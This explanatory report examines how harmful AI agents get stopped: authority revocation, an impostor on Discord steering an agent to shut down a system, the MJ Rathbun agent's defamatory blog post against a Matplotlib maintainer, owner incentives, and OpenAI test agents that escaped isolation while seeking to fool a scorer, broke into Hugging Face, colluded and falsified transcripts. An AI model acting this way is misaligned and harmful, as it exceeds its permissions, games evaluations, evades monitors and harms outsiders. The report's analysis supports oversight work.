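If the shop and the bakery both withdraw at 10:00, the system has to remove both delegations before making the second list. If it considers each withdrawal separately, it will find each time that the other business still authorises the comparison agent, and will leave the agent running though neither business still authorises it. When Liu and colleagues tried separate calculations on randomly generated networks, the system missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the combinations they sampled.

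Revocation can also stop too few agents. If the courier agent belongs to another company, a system that revokes only the agents visible to it might stop the comparison agent but not the courier.

Liu and colleagues tested these approaches on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested. In 13 of them, at least one agent had received authority from more than one source. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid source of authority. VERA kept the agent running in all 320, while revoking everything downstream always stopped it. Revoking only within one company's systems failed in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached an agent in another company. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, so the results do not show how often businesses share agents this way.

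Under VERA's rule, one valid source of authority is enough. But if the comparison agent needed approval from both the shop and the bakery, it should stop when either withdraws approval. VERA also does not specify how a revocation reaches the services that need it, and a service that has not yet received it may keep accepting the agent's requests.

The theft of a credential calls for a different response from an owner's change of mind. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything a credential's holder can do may be appropriate when the credential has been stolen. Drift's legitimate requests carried the same tokens as the thief's, so revoking all the tokens was sensible even though it interrupted genuine work.

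### An impostor who gives the order

A revocation can cause damage if the wrong person sends it. VERA requires the party that made a delegation to sign its revocation, and in the LangGraph test it rejected all 500 attempts by unauthorised signers. But many people control their agents through ordinary chat messages, which carry no signature of this kind.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a test of what an agent would do if a stranger claimed to be its owner. The agent took instructions on Discord, a chat service where users can choose their display names. The stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, "Chris", and made privileged requests in a channel where he had already spoken to the agent. The agent noticed that his user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not the owner's, and refused.

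The stranger then opened a new private channel under the same name. This time the agent, relying mainly on his display name and tone, accepted him as the owner and began preparing to shut down the system. This is the impostor case that Perez recounts.

As a partial remedy, *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. This would be better than relying on a name, but the model would still have to make the check, which it had just failed to do in the new channel. A safer design would have the agent's harness compare the IDs and discard commands from anyone but the owner before the model reads them.

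#### Making a stop easy for the right person

A strict identity check can also hinder the owner. Yue was away from her computer and had only minutes to act. If she had needed to enter a long password and an emailed code on her phone, she would have lost time, and the agent might have deleted the email containing the code.

One answer is to do most of the checking in advance. When the manager sets up the agent, she could register her phone, using the fingerprint or face recognition that unlocks it. She could then stop the agent with a tap and a quick scan, but a stranger using her display name could not. The phone should contact the harness or the service that issued the credentials, not the model.

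She might also want an employee to be able to stop the agent on her day off. She could give him a credential that can cancel orders and revoke tokens but cannot buy anything or change the agent's instructions, like the cancel-only credentials some exchanges offer. A thief who stole it could interrupt the shop's purchasing but not spend its money.

The check could also depend on what the command does. Most of the damage in the Discord case came from deleting files and handing over control, neither of which is necessary to stop an agent. If "stop" only paused the agent and kept its files, the owner could reverse a false stop, and a fairly light check might be enough. Deleting data, transferring control or restarting the agent would need stronger proof. But even a pause can do harm, since a rival could pause the agent repeatedly, and a paused trading agent may leave its owner's position unmanaged.

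None of these checks helps an owner if the thief has taken her own login. If the thief changes the password and registers another phone, the service will accept the thief's commands and reject hers. She then needs another way to prove who she is, such as calling the service and confirming details from when she opened the account. The thief can try this too, so the service may have to pause the agent while it works out who the owner is.

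## An unsupervised agent's attack on a software maintainer

Knight Capital, Summer Yue and Drift's customers all wanted the damage to stop because their own money, email or data was at risk. In February 2026, an agent that went by MJ Rathbun harmed a stranger instead, publishing a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular open-source Python library for drawing charts. The agent's anonymous owner, known in accounts of the case as the operator, kept it running for six more days.

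### The rejected code

Anyone can propose a change to Matplotlib's code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement. Willison noted that the agent was answering a request labelled "Good first issue".

Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers use this label for tasks that help new programmers join the project. He had spent longer writing up this task than the change itself would have taken him. Matplotlib also requires a human to take part in any new contribution, to limit volunteers' work. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a team struggling with a very large amount of AI-generated code. Shambaugh closed the agent's request. The maintainers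 later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected it from anyone.

The agent wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it in its GitHub reply. Shambaugh said the post contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

### How closely the operator watched

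The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. "I'm not going to tell you who I am," the operator wrote in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. The operator had been running the agent for about two weeks to test whether it could contribute to scientific software.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Yue's email. The operator had put it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own files, and given it separate accounts. This protected the operator's data but didn't protect other people. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made those companies less likely to notice a problem.

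In the operator's account of a normal day, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent looked for bugs, submitted fixes and answered comments, using scheduled jobs that it managed itself. The operator had told it to blog often so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long.

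The operator denies having read the attack before the agent published it, and does not say when they learned of it. After linking to the post on GitHub, the agent reported negative feedback to the operator, who replied, "you should act more professional". So the operator knew before coming forward that the agent had upset people at Matplotlib, and could have read the blog to find out why.

The operator in this case could have shut down the virtual machine, withdrawn the agent's GitHub credentials or taken down the post, although a comment from the agent's account argued that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator has not explained why the agent kept running. Shambaugh suspects that the operator saw the story spreading and was too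 interested in the experiment to end it.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. By the time he wrote about the operator's statement, the agent's GitHub account was inactive, which is the only public sign that the agent stopped.

### What Shambaugh could do

Shambaugh could reject the agent's code, but he could not stop the agent or find out whose it was. He asked people running OpenClaw to check whether the agent was theirs. To rule out false claims, he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. Nobody claimed the agent until its operator did so in an anonymous post.

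GitHub could presumably have suspended the account, which the agent used for its blog as well as its code. Shambaugh asked the company not to delete it, because he wanted to keep a public record.

Shambaugh's main defence was to publish his own account on the same day, which took him hours. He thinks he was unusually well prepared. He knew how OpenClaw worked, so he recognised that the attack's author was an agent and not an obsessive person who might come after him. He had also removed his personal details from data brokers' databases and frozen his credit reports. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Someone with less time or knowledge might well have suffered more harm.

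### What remains unverified

The operator is anonymous and has not released the agent's logs, so the only independent record is the agent's public activity on GitHub. Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence he cites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours and wrote long posts faster than a person could |
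| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send it messages throughout, and may have made up the later statement |
| A person wrote the attack and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people often pose as agents online |

The 59 hours ran from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. This timing is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, since the operator could have sent one short instruction at any time. The operator's denial is also inconclusive because it includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", though the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not". The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) lists the case under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the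 post.

It is also unclear who made the agent so combative. Each OpenClaw agent has a text file, called a soul document, that describes its personality. This agent's file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with a rule against being offensive. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when those two lines appeared. An owner who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions has even more reason to check what the agent is doing.

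### Why an owner may let the harm continue

If the operator's account is true, they had a working control and enough information to prompt a closer look. But they lacked a strong reason to act, and a simple calculation helps explain why.

Let *b* be the owner's benefit from each hour the agent runs, *H* the expected harm to others in that hour, and *q* the share of that harm the owner expects to pay for. Stopping the agent is worthwhile for society as a whole when *H* is greater than *b*, but an owner who considers only their own gains and losses will stop it only when *qH* is greater than *b*.

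Suppose the agent is worth $50 an hour to its owner and does $400 an hour of harm, and the owner expects to pay for 5 per cent of that harm. Stopping the agent would make people $350 an hour better off overall. But the owner expects to pay only $20 an hour, so they gain $30 an hour by letting it run. Over six days, the owner would gain $4,320 and the agent would do $57,600 of harm. The owner would stop it only if the harm rose above $1,000 an hour, or if they expected to pay for more than 12.5 per cent of it.

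A figure as low as 5 per cent is easy to reach. Suppose the victim has a one-in-five chance of identifying the owner, then an even chance of winning a claim, and recovers half the loss if the claim succeeds. The expected recovery is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent of the loss. For Knight Capital the comparable share was close to 100 per cent, since most of the loss was its own.

The calculation leaves out conscience, which matters a good deal in practice. In this example, an owner would stop the agent if a stranger's loss of a dollar bothered them as much as losing eight cents of their own. Most people probably care at least that much about a stranger they can see being hurt. But an owner who doesn't look, or doesn't believe the harm is real, won't feel guilty. The operator's apology to Shambaugh was conditional, beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

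The calculation also holds the owner's benefit, *b*, fixed. If Shambaugh is right about the operator's curiosity, the attack made the agent more interesting to run, so *b* rose along with the harm.

Better controls could make an owner more willing to act. The calculation so far assumes that the owner must give up all of the agent's work. If the owner could block only its blog posts, and lose only $5 an hour of usefulness, even an expected payment of $20 an hour would be enough reason to do so. The operator seems to have had that option, since the agent could have kept fixing bugs without a blog.

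#### An owner who cannot pay

Some owners could not pay for the harm even if the victim were certain to find them and win in court. A person who cannot pay what a court orders is "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities, because they ignore any loss beyond what they own.

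Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each hour of causing $1,000,000 of harm, perhaps by corrupting another company's records. The expected harm is $1,000 an hour. If the owner has only $20,000, their expected loss is at most $20 an hour. If the agent brings them a benefit of $50 an hour, they let it run.

The harm has about a 15 per cent chance of happening within a week. The owner earns up to $8,400 in that time and risks $20,000, while other people risk the remaining $980,000. Larger damages would make no difference, because the owner would still lose only $20,000. The owner would need more than $50,000 in assets before the risk outweighed the benefit. A wealthy owner could deliberately create the same problem by running the agent through a company with very little money.

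This owner would still pay $10 an hour for a check on the agent's actions that removed the risk, because it would avoid an expected loss of $20 an hour. The owner would not pay $30 an hour for such a check, even though it would prevent $1,000 an hour of expected harm.

Compulsory insurance could help with larger precautions. An insurer that had to pay the full $1,000,000 would need to charge about $1,000 an hour for the unchecked agent, and nobody would pay that to gain $50. It could charge much less if the owner used the $30 check. But the insurer would have to know what the agent could do and whether the owner was using the check, or it would charge careful and careless owners the same.

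#### The cost of watching

In practice, someone has to spend time watching the agent to find out about harm, and usually nothing is wrong. So far, we have assumed that the owner knows about the harm without this effort.

Suppose the agent goes wrong about once every 1,000 hours and, if nobody is watching, does $400 an hour of harm for six days. The owner expects to pay for half of that harm, so they would stop the agent if they knew. Stopping it at once would save them a net $150 an hour for 144 hours, or $21,600. Averaged over 1,000 hours of running, that makes continuous watching worth about $22 an hour to the owner. If watching costs the owner $30 an hour in time, they won't do it. But it would be worth about $50 an hour to everyone combined, so the owner watches too little.

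A daily check is much better value than continuous watching. If it costs $5, or about 20 cents an hour, and finds a problem after 12 hours on average, it saves the owner almost as much. An owner who bears a moderate share of the risk therefore has good reason to check the agent once a day, even if they cannot watch it continuously. A daily look at MJ Rathbun's blog would probably have revealed the attack on the day it appeared.

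The owner who expects to pay only 5 per cent would let the agent continue whatever the daily check found, so even that check is worthless to them. If courts treat an owner who knew about the harm more harshly than one who did not, an owner with little intention of stopping the agent may even be safer not looking. Telling the agent not to ask questions saves time and also leaves fewer messages showing what the owner knew.

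### Whether liability restores the incentive

A natural remedy is to make owners pay for the harm their agents do. If *q* is 1, the owner's calculation matches everyone else's, and the decision to stop the agent can stay with the person who knows most about its task. This should work reasonably well for many businesses. The print shop, for example, has an address, a bank account and some insurance. If its agent's constant price checks bring down a paper merchant's website, and the merchant can trace them to the shop, the manager can expect a bill. If she expected to pay 80 per cent of a $400-an-hour loss, she would give up $50 an hour to avoid it.

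Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack in an article containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. A reporter had used AI, which made them up. Within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Both were identifiable and had reputations to protect, unlike the operator of MJ Rathbun.

Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asks who would be held responsible if an agent sold someone faulty goods or stole their deposit. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes the similar point that regulators must be able to identify people who use agents maliciously before they can hold them to account. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and agents traceable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

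Better traceability could change the owner's decision in the first example, even if courts were no more generous. If the victim's chance of identifying the owner rose from one in five to four in five, the owner's expected share would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. The expected payment would then be $80 an hour, enough to make stopping worthwhile.

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* proposes permanent identifiers linking agents to their users, but these could be hard to enforce. An owner can run an agent on their own computer, using a model that anyone can download, so no company need know whose it is. A platform could refuse agents without an identifier only if it could tell them from people. Identification could also expose people who have good reasons to write anonymously. The essay's proposal would therefore still allow anonymous social media accounts, but require identification for things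 like renting large amounts of computing power. An agent that needs only a blog and a modest computer might remain hard to trace.

Liability therefore depends on an owner whom the victim can identify, who has enough money to pay damages and who watches the agent closely enough to notice the harm. If any one of these conditions is missing, the agent may keep running. MJ Rathbun's operator was not identifiable and did little to supervise the agent, and nobody knows whether they could have paid.

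Even when all three hold, liability influences an owner mainly through the prospect of paying damages later. It gives the victim no way to stop the agent immediately, and a court may take years to put a value on the harm to their reputation. An owner who underestimates the harm, or expects the victim to give up, will let the agent run too long. Perez observes more generally that whoever profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it. An owner who wants the harm is a different problem, because they see it as part of the benefit.

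### Agents without an owner

If an agent's owner has vanished or given up the means to stop it, threatening the owner with a bill won't get the agent shut down. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, raised this possibility in a 2024 Atlantic article, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*. As Perez recounts, Zittrain warned that agents could become like space junk unless there was a framework specifying "under what authority to turn them off". Old satellites stay in orbit after their operators have lost interest, and can still damage working ones. An agent could similarly keep sending messages or placing orders long after its purpose had passed.

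There seems to be no well-documented case yet of an AI agent that kept running after its owner vanished or permanently lost control of it. MJ Rathbun appeared to be one for several days, but it had an operator the whole time. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hyperdimensional still treated agents with no owner as a future development. OpenAI's agents had escaped its control, but they were still running on its computers, so someone could have switched them off.

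The closest precedent is the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Its author, a graduate student, Robert Morris, had not meant it to do damage, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed computers around the United States. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

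Morris knew his worm was causing harm and wanted to stop it, but he had released it without a working way to do so. The worm was a simple program that could not plan or earn money, and administrators removed it machine by machine. An AI agent might be harder to find if it could move between computers or change its methods.

Cost is the main natural limit on abandoned agents, because running a capable model takes a lot of computing power and somebody has to pay for it. If an owner leaves $300 of credit with a cloud company and the agent uses $5 a day, the agent will stop after 60 days. If the owner has left a card on file, the agent may keep running until the card expires or the bank closes the account, as a shopping agent might after its owner dies.

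An agent that could earn its own money would not have this limit. Hyperdimensional calls such agents "self-sovereign", a term it takes from the AI researcher Dawn Song. They would decide for themselves what to do, pay for their own computing, spread across several providers and adapt as conditions changed. The essay expects competition to reduce their earnings from ordinary online work, which might push some towards crime. It acknowledges that no one knows how many could support themselves.

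Until then, an abandoned agent will usually depend on a company that provides its server, model or accounts. That company will often have the technical means to stop the agent, but it is less clear that the company has halt authority when the bills are paid and the agent has broken no rule that the company can see. The company may also be unable to tell whether the owner has gone or is just on a long holiday.

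One answer is to require owners to confirm regularly that they are still there. A cloud company could ask the owner every 30 days to renew an agent's permission to run, and suspend the agent if the owner did not reply. This would work like the timed cancel-all on an exchange, with a much longer timer. The company would have to require something the agent could not supply, such as a fingerprint scan on the owner's phone, or the agent might renew its own permission. It should also keep a suspended agent's files for a while, in case the owner had missed the message.

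A renewal rule would limit how long a forgotten agent could run. It would have made no difference to Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's operator was still reading the agent's messages and could have renewed it with a tap.

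## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a test when hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's own models and computers, but OpenAI failed to stop them in time. Hugging Face shut them out six days before OpenAI began to stop the test. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who was anonymous, paid little attention to the agent and had little reason to stop it, OpenAI had security specialists, enough money to pay for the damage and a reputation to protect.

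The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main outside account. They found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. These agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and that search led to the attack.

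OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack.

### The attack and the response

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give most of the following sequence. Times are in UTC.

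| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from one of Hugging Face's internal servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face has traced, after its security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
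| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably behind the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible |
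| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed |

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, from early Saturday until Hugging Face ended it on Monday afternoon. By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

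Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but nobody gave these signs a high enough priority or put them together while the attack was spreading, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the consultancy noze's summary of Hugging Face's later and more detailed account. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

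Hugging Face may not have ended the attack on its own. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. A time limit on each run would not easily explain it, since two batches that had started at different times stopped together. Hugging Face traced 1,130 further actions to 13 July, however, so the attack had not yet stopped.

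OpenAI learned of its part in the attack almost by accident. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's systems, and nothing then connected them with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

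The two companies' accounts support each other on the days they both cover, but the evidence on OpenAI's response comes mainly from OpenAI. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and did not examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

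### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

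OpenAI's knowledge of the task may have worked against it here, though such knowledge is usually a good reason to leave the decision with the owner. In a hacking test, probing a network looks like part of the job. A stranger who saw the same activity without that explanation might have been quicker to treat it as an attack.

On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the internal service, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again early the next day. Stopping the agents gave OpenAI time to investigate, but it restarted the tests before it understood how the agents were cooperating.

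Some of OpenAI's staff therefore knew about the message board weeks before the attack, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp its significance. The condition that the owner knows of the harm can be hard for a large company to meet, because the employee who sees a problem may not recognise it or have the authority to act. OpenAI has since said it will specify which kinds of behaviour employees must report to more senior staff and who can decide to pause or end the work.

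OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards on its commercial products, which it states would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake when it gave one trading group automatic shutdowns but left SMARS without them.

### The parts of the time to stop

The time it takes to stop an agent has four parts. Detection is the time until someone notices that something is wrong. Attribution is the time it takes to work out whose agent is responsible. Decision is the time until someone with halt authority orders a stop, and execution is the time until the stop takes effect.

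| Part | OpenAI's time in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days and 7 hours from the first intrusion into Hugging Face to the alert on 19 July |
| Attribution | Nine days from the first intrusion until OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |
| Decision | At most 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
| Execution | Ten days from the first stopped runs until OpenAI shut down the last version of the research models |

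The parts can overlap or come in a different order. OpenAI began stopping the test the day before it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, because of what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. An agent that harmed only outsiders might not have set off an alert.

OpenAI began stopping the runs almost 205 hours after the first intrusion, and detection took up 97 per cent of that time. In the remaining hours, after the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. They also took control of one of the machines that the test environment ran on and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before OpenAI began stopping the runs, one agent solved the task it had been set.

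By then OpenAI no longer fully controlled its own computers. In the early hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and OpenAI had to rebuild a whole group of machines. It could still stop the agents, but an owner in this position should not assume that its usual controls work.

#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover another case. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery.

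These dates do not show how long the agent was active. If it ran for a few hours, it had finished weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to stop.

The delay in notifying the government is a separate problem, because the affected organisation may need to change passwords, check its records or warn people whose information was exposed, and it cannot start until it knows about the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of its own alert, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and replaced the stolen credentials.

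### Control Room

In early September, Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a way to shut down its systems automatically. On 9 November, the company announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any job that uses a model on its research computers.

The difficulty with stopping a large AI system is that it runs on many machines at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Control Room gets around this by making every job ask for permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the process:

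1. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number.
2. The job includes this number whenever it asks a model for output.
3. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, the software refuses the request.

This is an enforced stop, and it does not depend on each research project's code, which changes often and may contain mistakes. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

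OpenAI says the delay lasts at most 35 seconds. It happens because the software briefly reuses a recent permission instead of checking each request. Services that check an agent's token locally have the same weakness. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The clock starts when Control Room receives the instruction to stop, so it doesn't include the time anyone takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the research process may keep running after the stop, although it gets no more output from the model. Programs that an agent has already started elsewhere could keep running too. In July the agents had installed programs on Hugging Face's servers that fetched and carried out their commands. Control Room would have cut off new commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the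 programs.

#### How much time it would have saved

If OpenAI had been using Control Room in July, but had noticed the problem and made its decision at the same times, the runs would have ended by about 17:38 on 19 July. This would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents had already been out of its systems for six days. Control Room could have helped more over the next ten days, because a central record of every job would probably have made it easier to find the version of the model that OpenAI missed until 29 July.

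A fast response would matter much more if detection were quick. On 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face traced 7,677 actions to the attackers, just over five a minute. At that rate, agents could take about three actions during Control Room's 35 seconds and nearly 1,800 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to respond to the alert. In the eight days before the alert, they could have taken more than 60,000.

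OpenAI has also tried to decide faster whether to stop a process. Under a rule described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 19 July, this rule would have ended the runs by about 12:34, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

The rule might not have helped on 27 June. The staff on call knew the alert was genuine and had found its cause, but they did not think it was serious enough to stop the run. A deadline limits how long an owner can delay while it investigates, but the owner can still reach the wrong answer within that time.

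Letting a monitor trigger the stop may bring the larger gain. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model now monitors each of OpenAI's most advanced models during training and can trigger Control Room to stop the job. OpenAI says this kind of monitor caught an incident in September, when a model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

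An automatic monitor does not have to wait for a human decision, but it still has to detect the problem, which could be difficult if agents interfere with the evidence. METR found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A monitor that is too sensitive would also stop legitimate research, and its operators might learn to ignore it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of its alerts were false.

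### What a victim can do alone

Hugging Face protected itself without OpenAI's help. It closed the weaknesses the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt affected machines and cut network access. None of this required it to know who owned the agents. Scott Shambaugh had no comparable defence, because the attack on him appeared on a website he did not control.

Even so, it is hard to keep a capable agent out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the agent changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. The agent could get back in through any path the defenders had missed. Cutting network access is more reliable because it closes many paths at once, but it can interrupt the victim's own work.

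A victim may also depend on other companies for its defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety controls blocked the attacker's commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A company the size of the print shop probably wouldn't have a suitable model ready, or anyone who knew how to use it.

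The greater limitation is that blocking an agent protects only the victim that blocks it. Hugging Face's decision to cut off access did not end any runs on OpenAI's computers. The agents had already used an account at another company to store stolen data and taken over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face could not protect either of them. Six days later, agents in OpenAI's tests were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

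If an agent tries to break into ten companies and nine block it, the tenth is no safer. It may be less safe, because the agent has more time to spend on it. Each company also has to pay for its own defence, whereas the owner could protect all ten by stopping the agent once.

Striking back at the agent would be risky and generally illegal. US computer crime law has no general exception for a victim who breaks into an attacker's computer. The computer that appeared to be attacking Hugging Face often belonged to someone else. Disabling the Modal customer's program would have harmed another victim, and the agents could have moved to a different machine.

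A victim can usually do more good by telling others what it has found. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it publicly on 16 July, three days after the last action it traced. It advised its users to replace their credentials. Its records also helped OpenAI recognise the agents as its own, although OpenAI made the connection only after its own alert led it to the stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

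During those five days, Hugging Face could not ask anyone to stop the agents, because it did not know which company's model they were using or whether someone had downloaded the model and was running it privately. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a halt, but a government with that power would have had the same problem until someone identified the owner. Such a government could have asked every large developer to check its systems, but OpenAI already knew about the attack on 17 July and contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer.

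## Owners who refuse to stop

OpenAI began stopping its agents within six hours of noticing that they were breaking into its systems. Other owners know what their agents are doing and want it to continue. MJ Rathbun's operator might have acted sooner if they had suffered more from the harm. But an owner who profits from the harm loses money by stopping, so they may never use their controls, however good those are.

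When an owner refuses to stop an agent, someone else has to decide whether it should stop. This is fairly easy when the owner is a fraudster or a spy, but much harder when the owner and the person complaining disagree about whether there is any harm.

### Sarao's cancelled orders

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) from his home in London. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and the price of his rose and fell with the S&P 500 index of US shares. He used a program that followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The main accounts of what he did are the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, and the *Criminal Complaint* (2015) from the US Department of Justice.

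Traders on the CME could see the ten best prices on each side of the market. Many of them took a large number of sell orders as a sign that the price was about to fall. In June 2009 Sarao asked for changes to his trading software, including a "cancel if close" function that would withdraw an order if the market price approached it. The finished program worked like this:

1. It placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each a little above the lowest price at which anyone was offering to sell. Buyers take the cheapest offer first, so they were unlikely to reach his.
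2. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved the orders to keep them at a safe distance.
3. Other traders saw what looked like a flood of sellers, and the price fell. Sarao sold contracts and bought them back more cheaply.
4. He switched the program off, which cancelled the orders. The price usually recovered, and he profited again by buying before it did.

On 4 May 2010, for example, the program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at prices from $1,173.25 to $1,174, when the lowest offer was $1,172.50. It changed these orders 608 times in 12 minutes and then cancelled them without selling any contracts. A 25-cent price movement was worth $12.50 per contract, so a trader who sold 1,000 contracts and bought them back 25 cents lower would make $12,500. Sarao ran the program 31 times that day and made $876,823.

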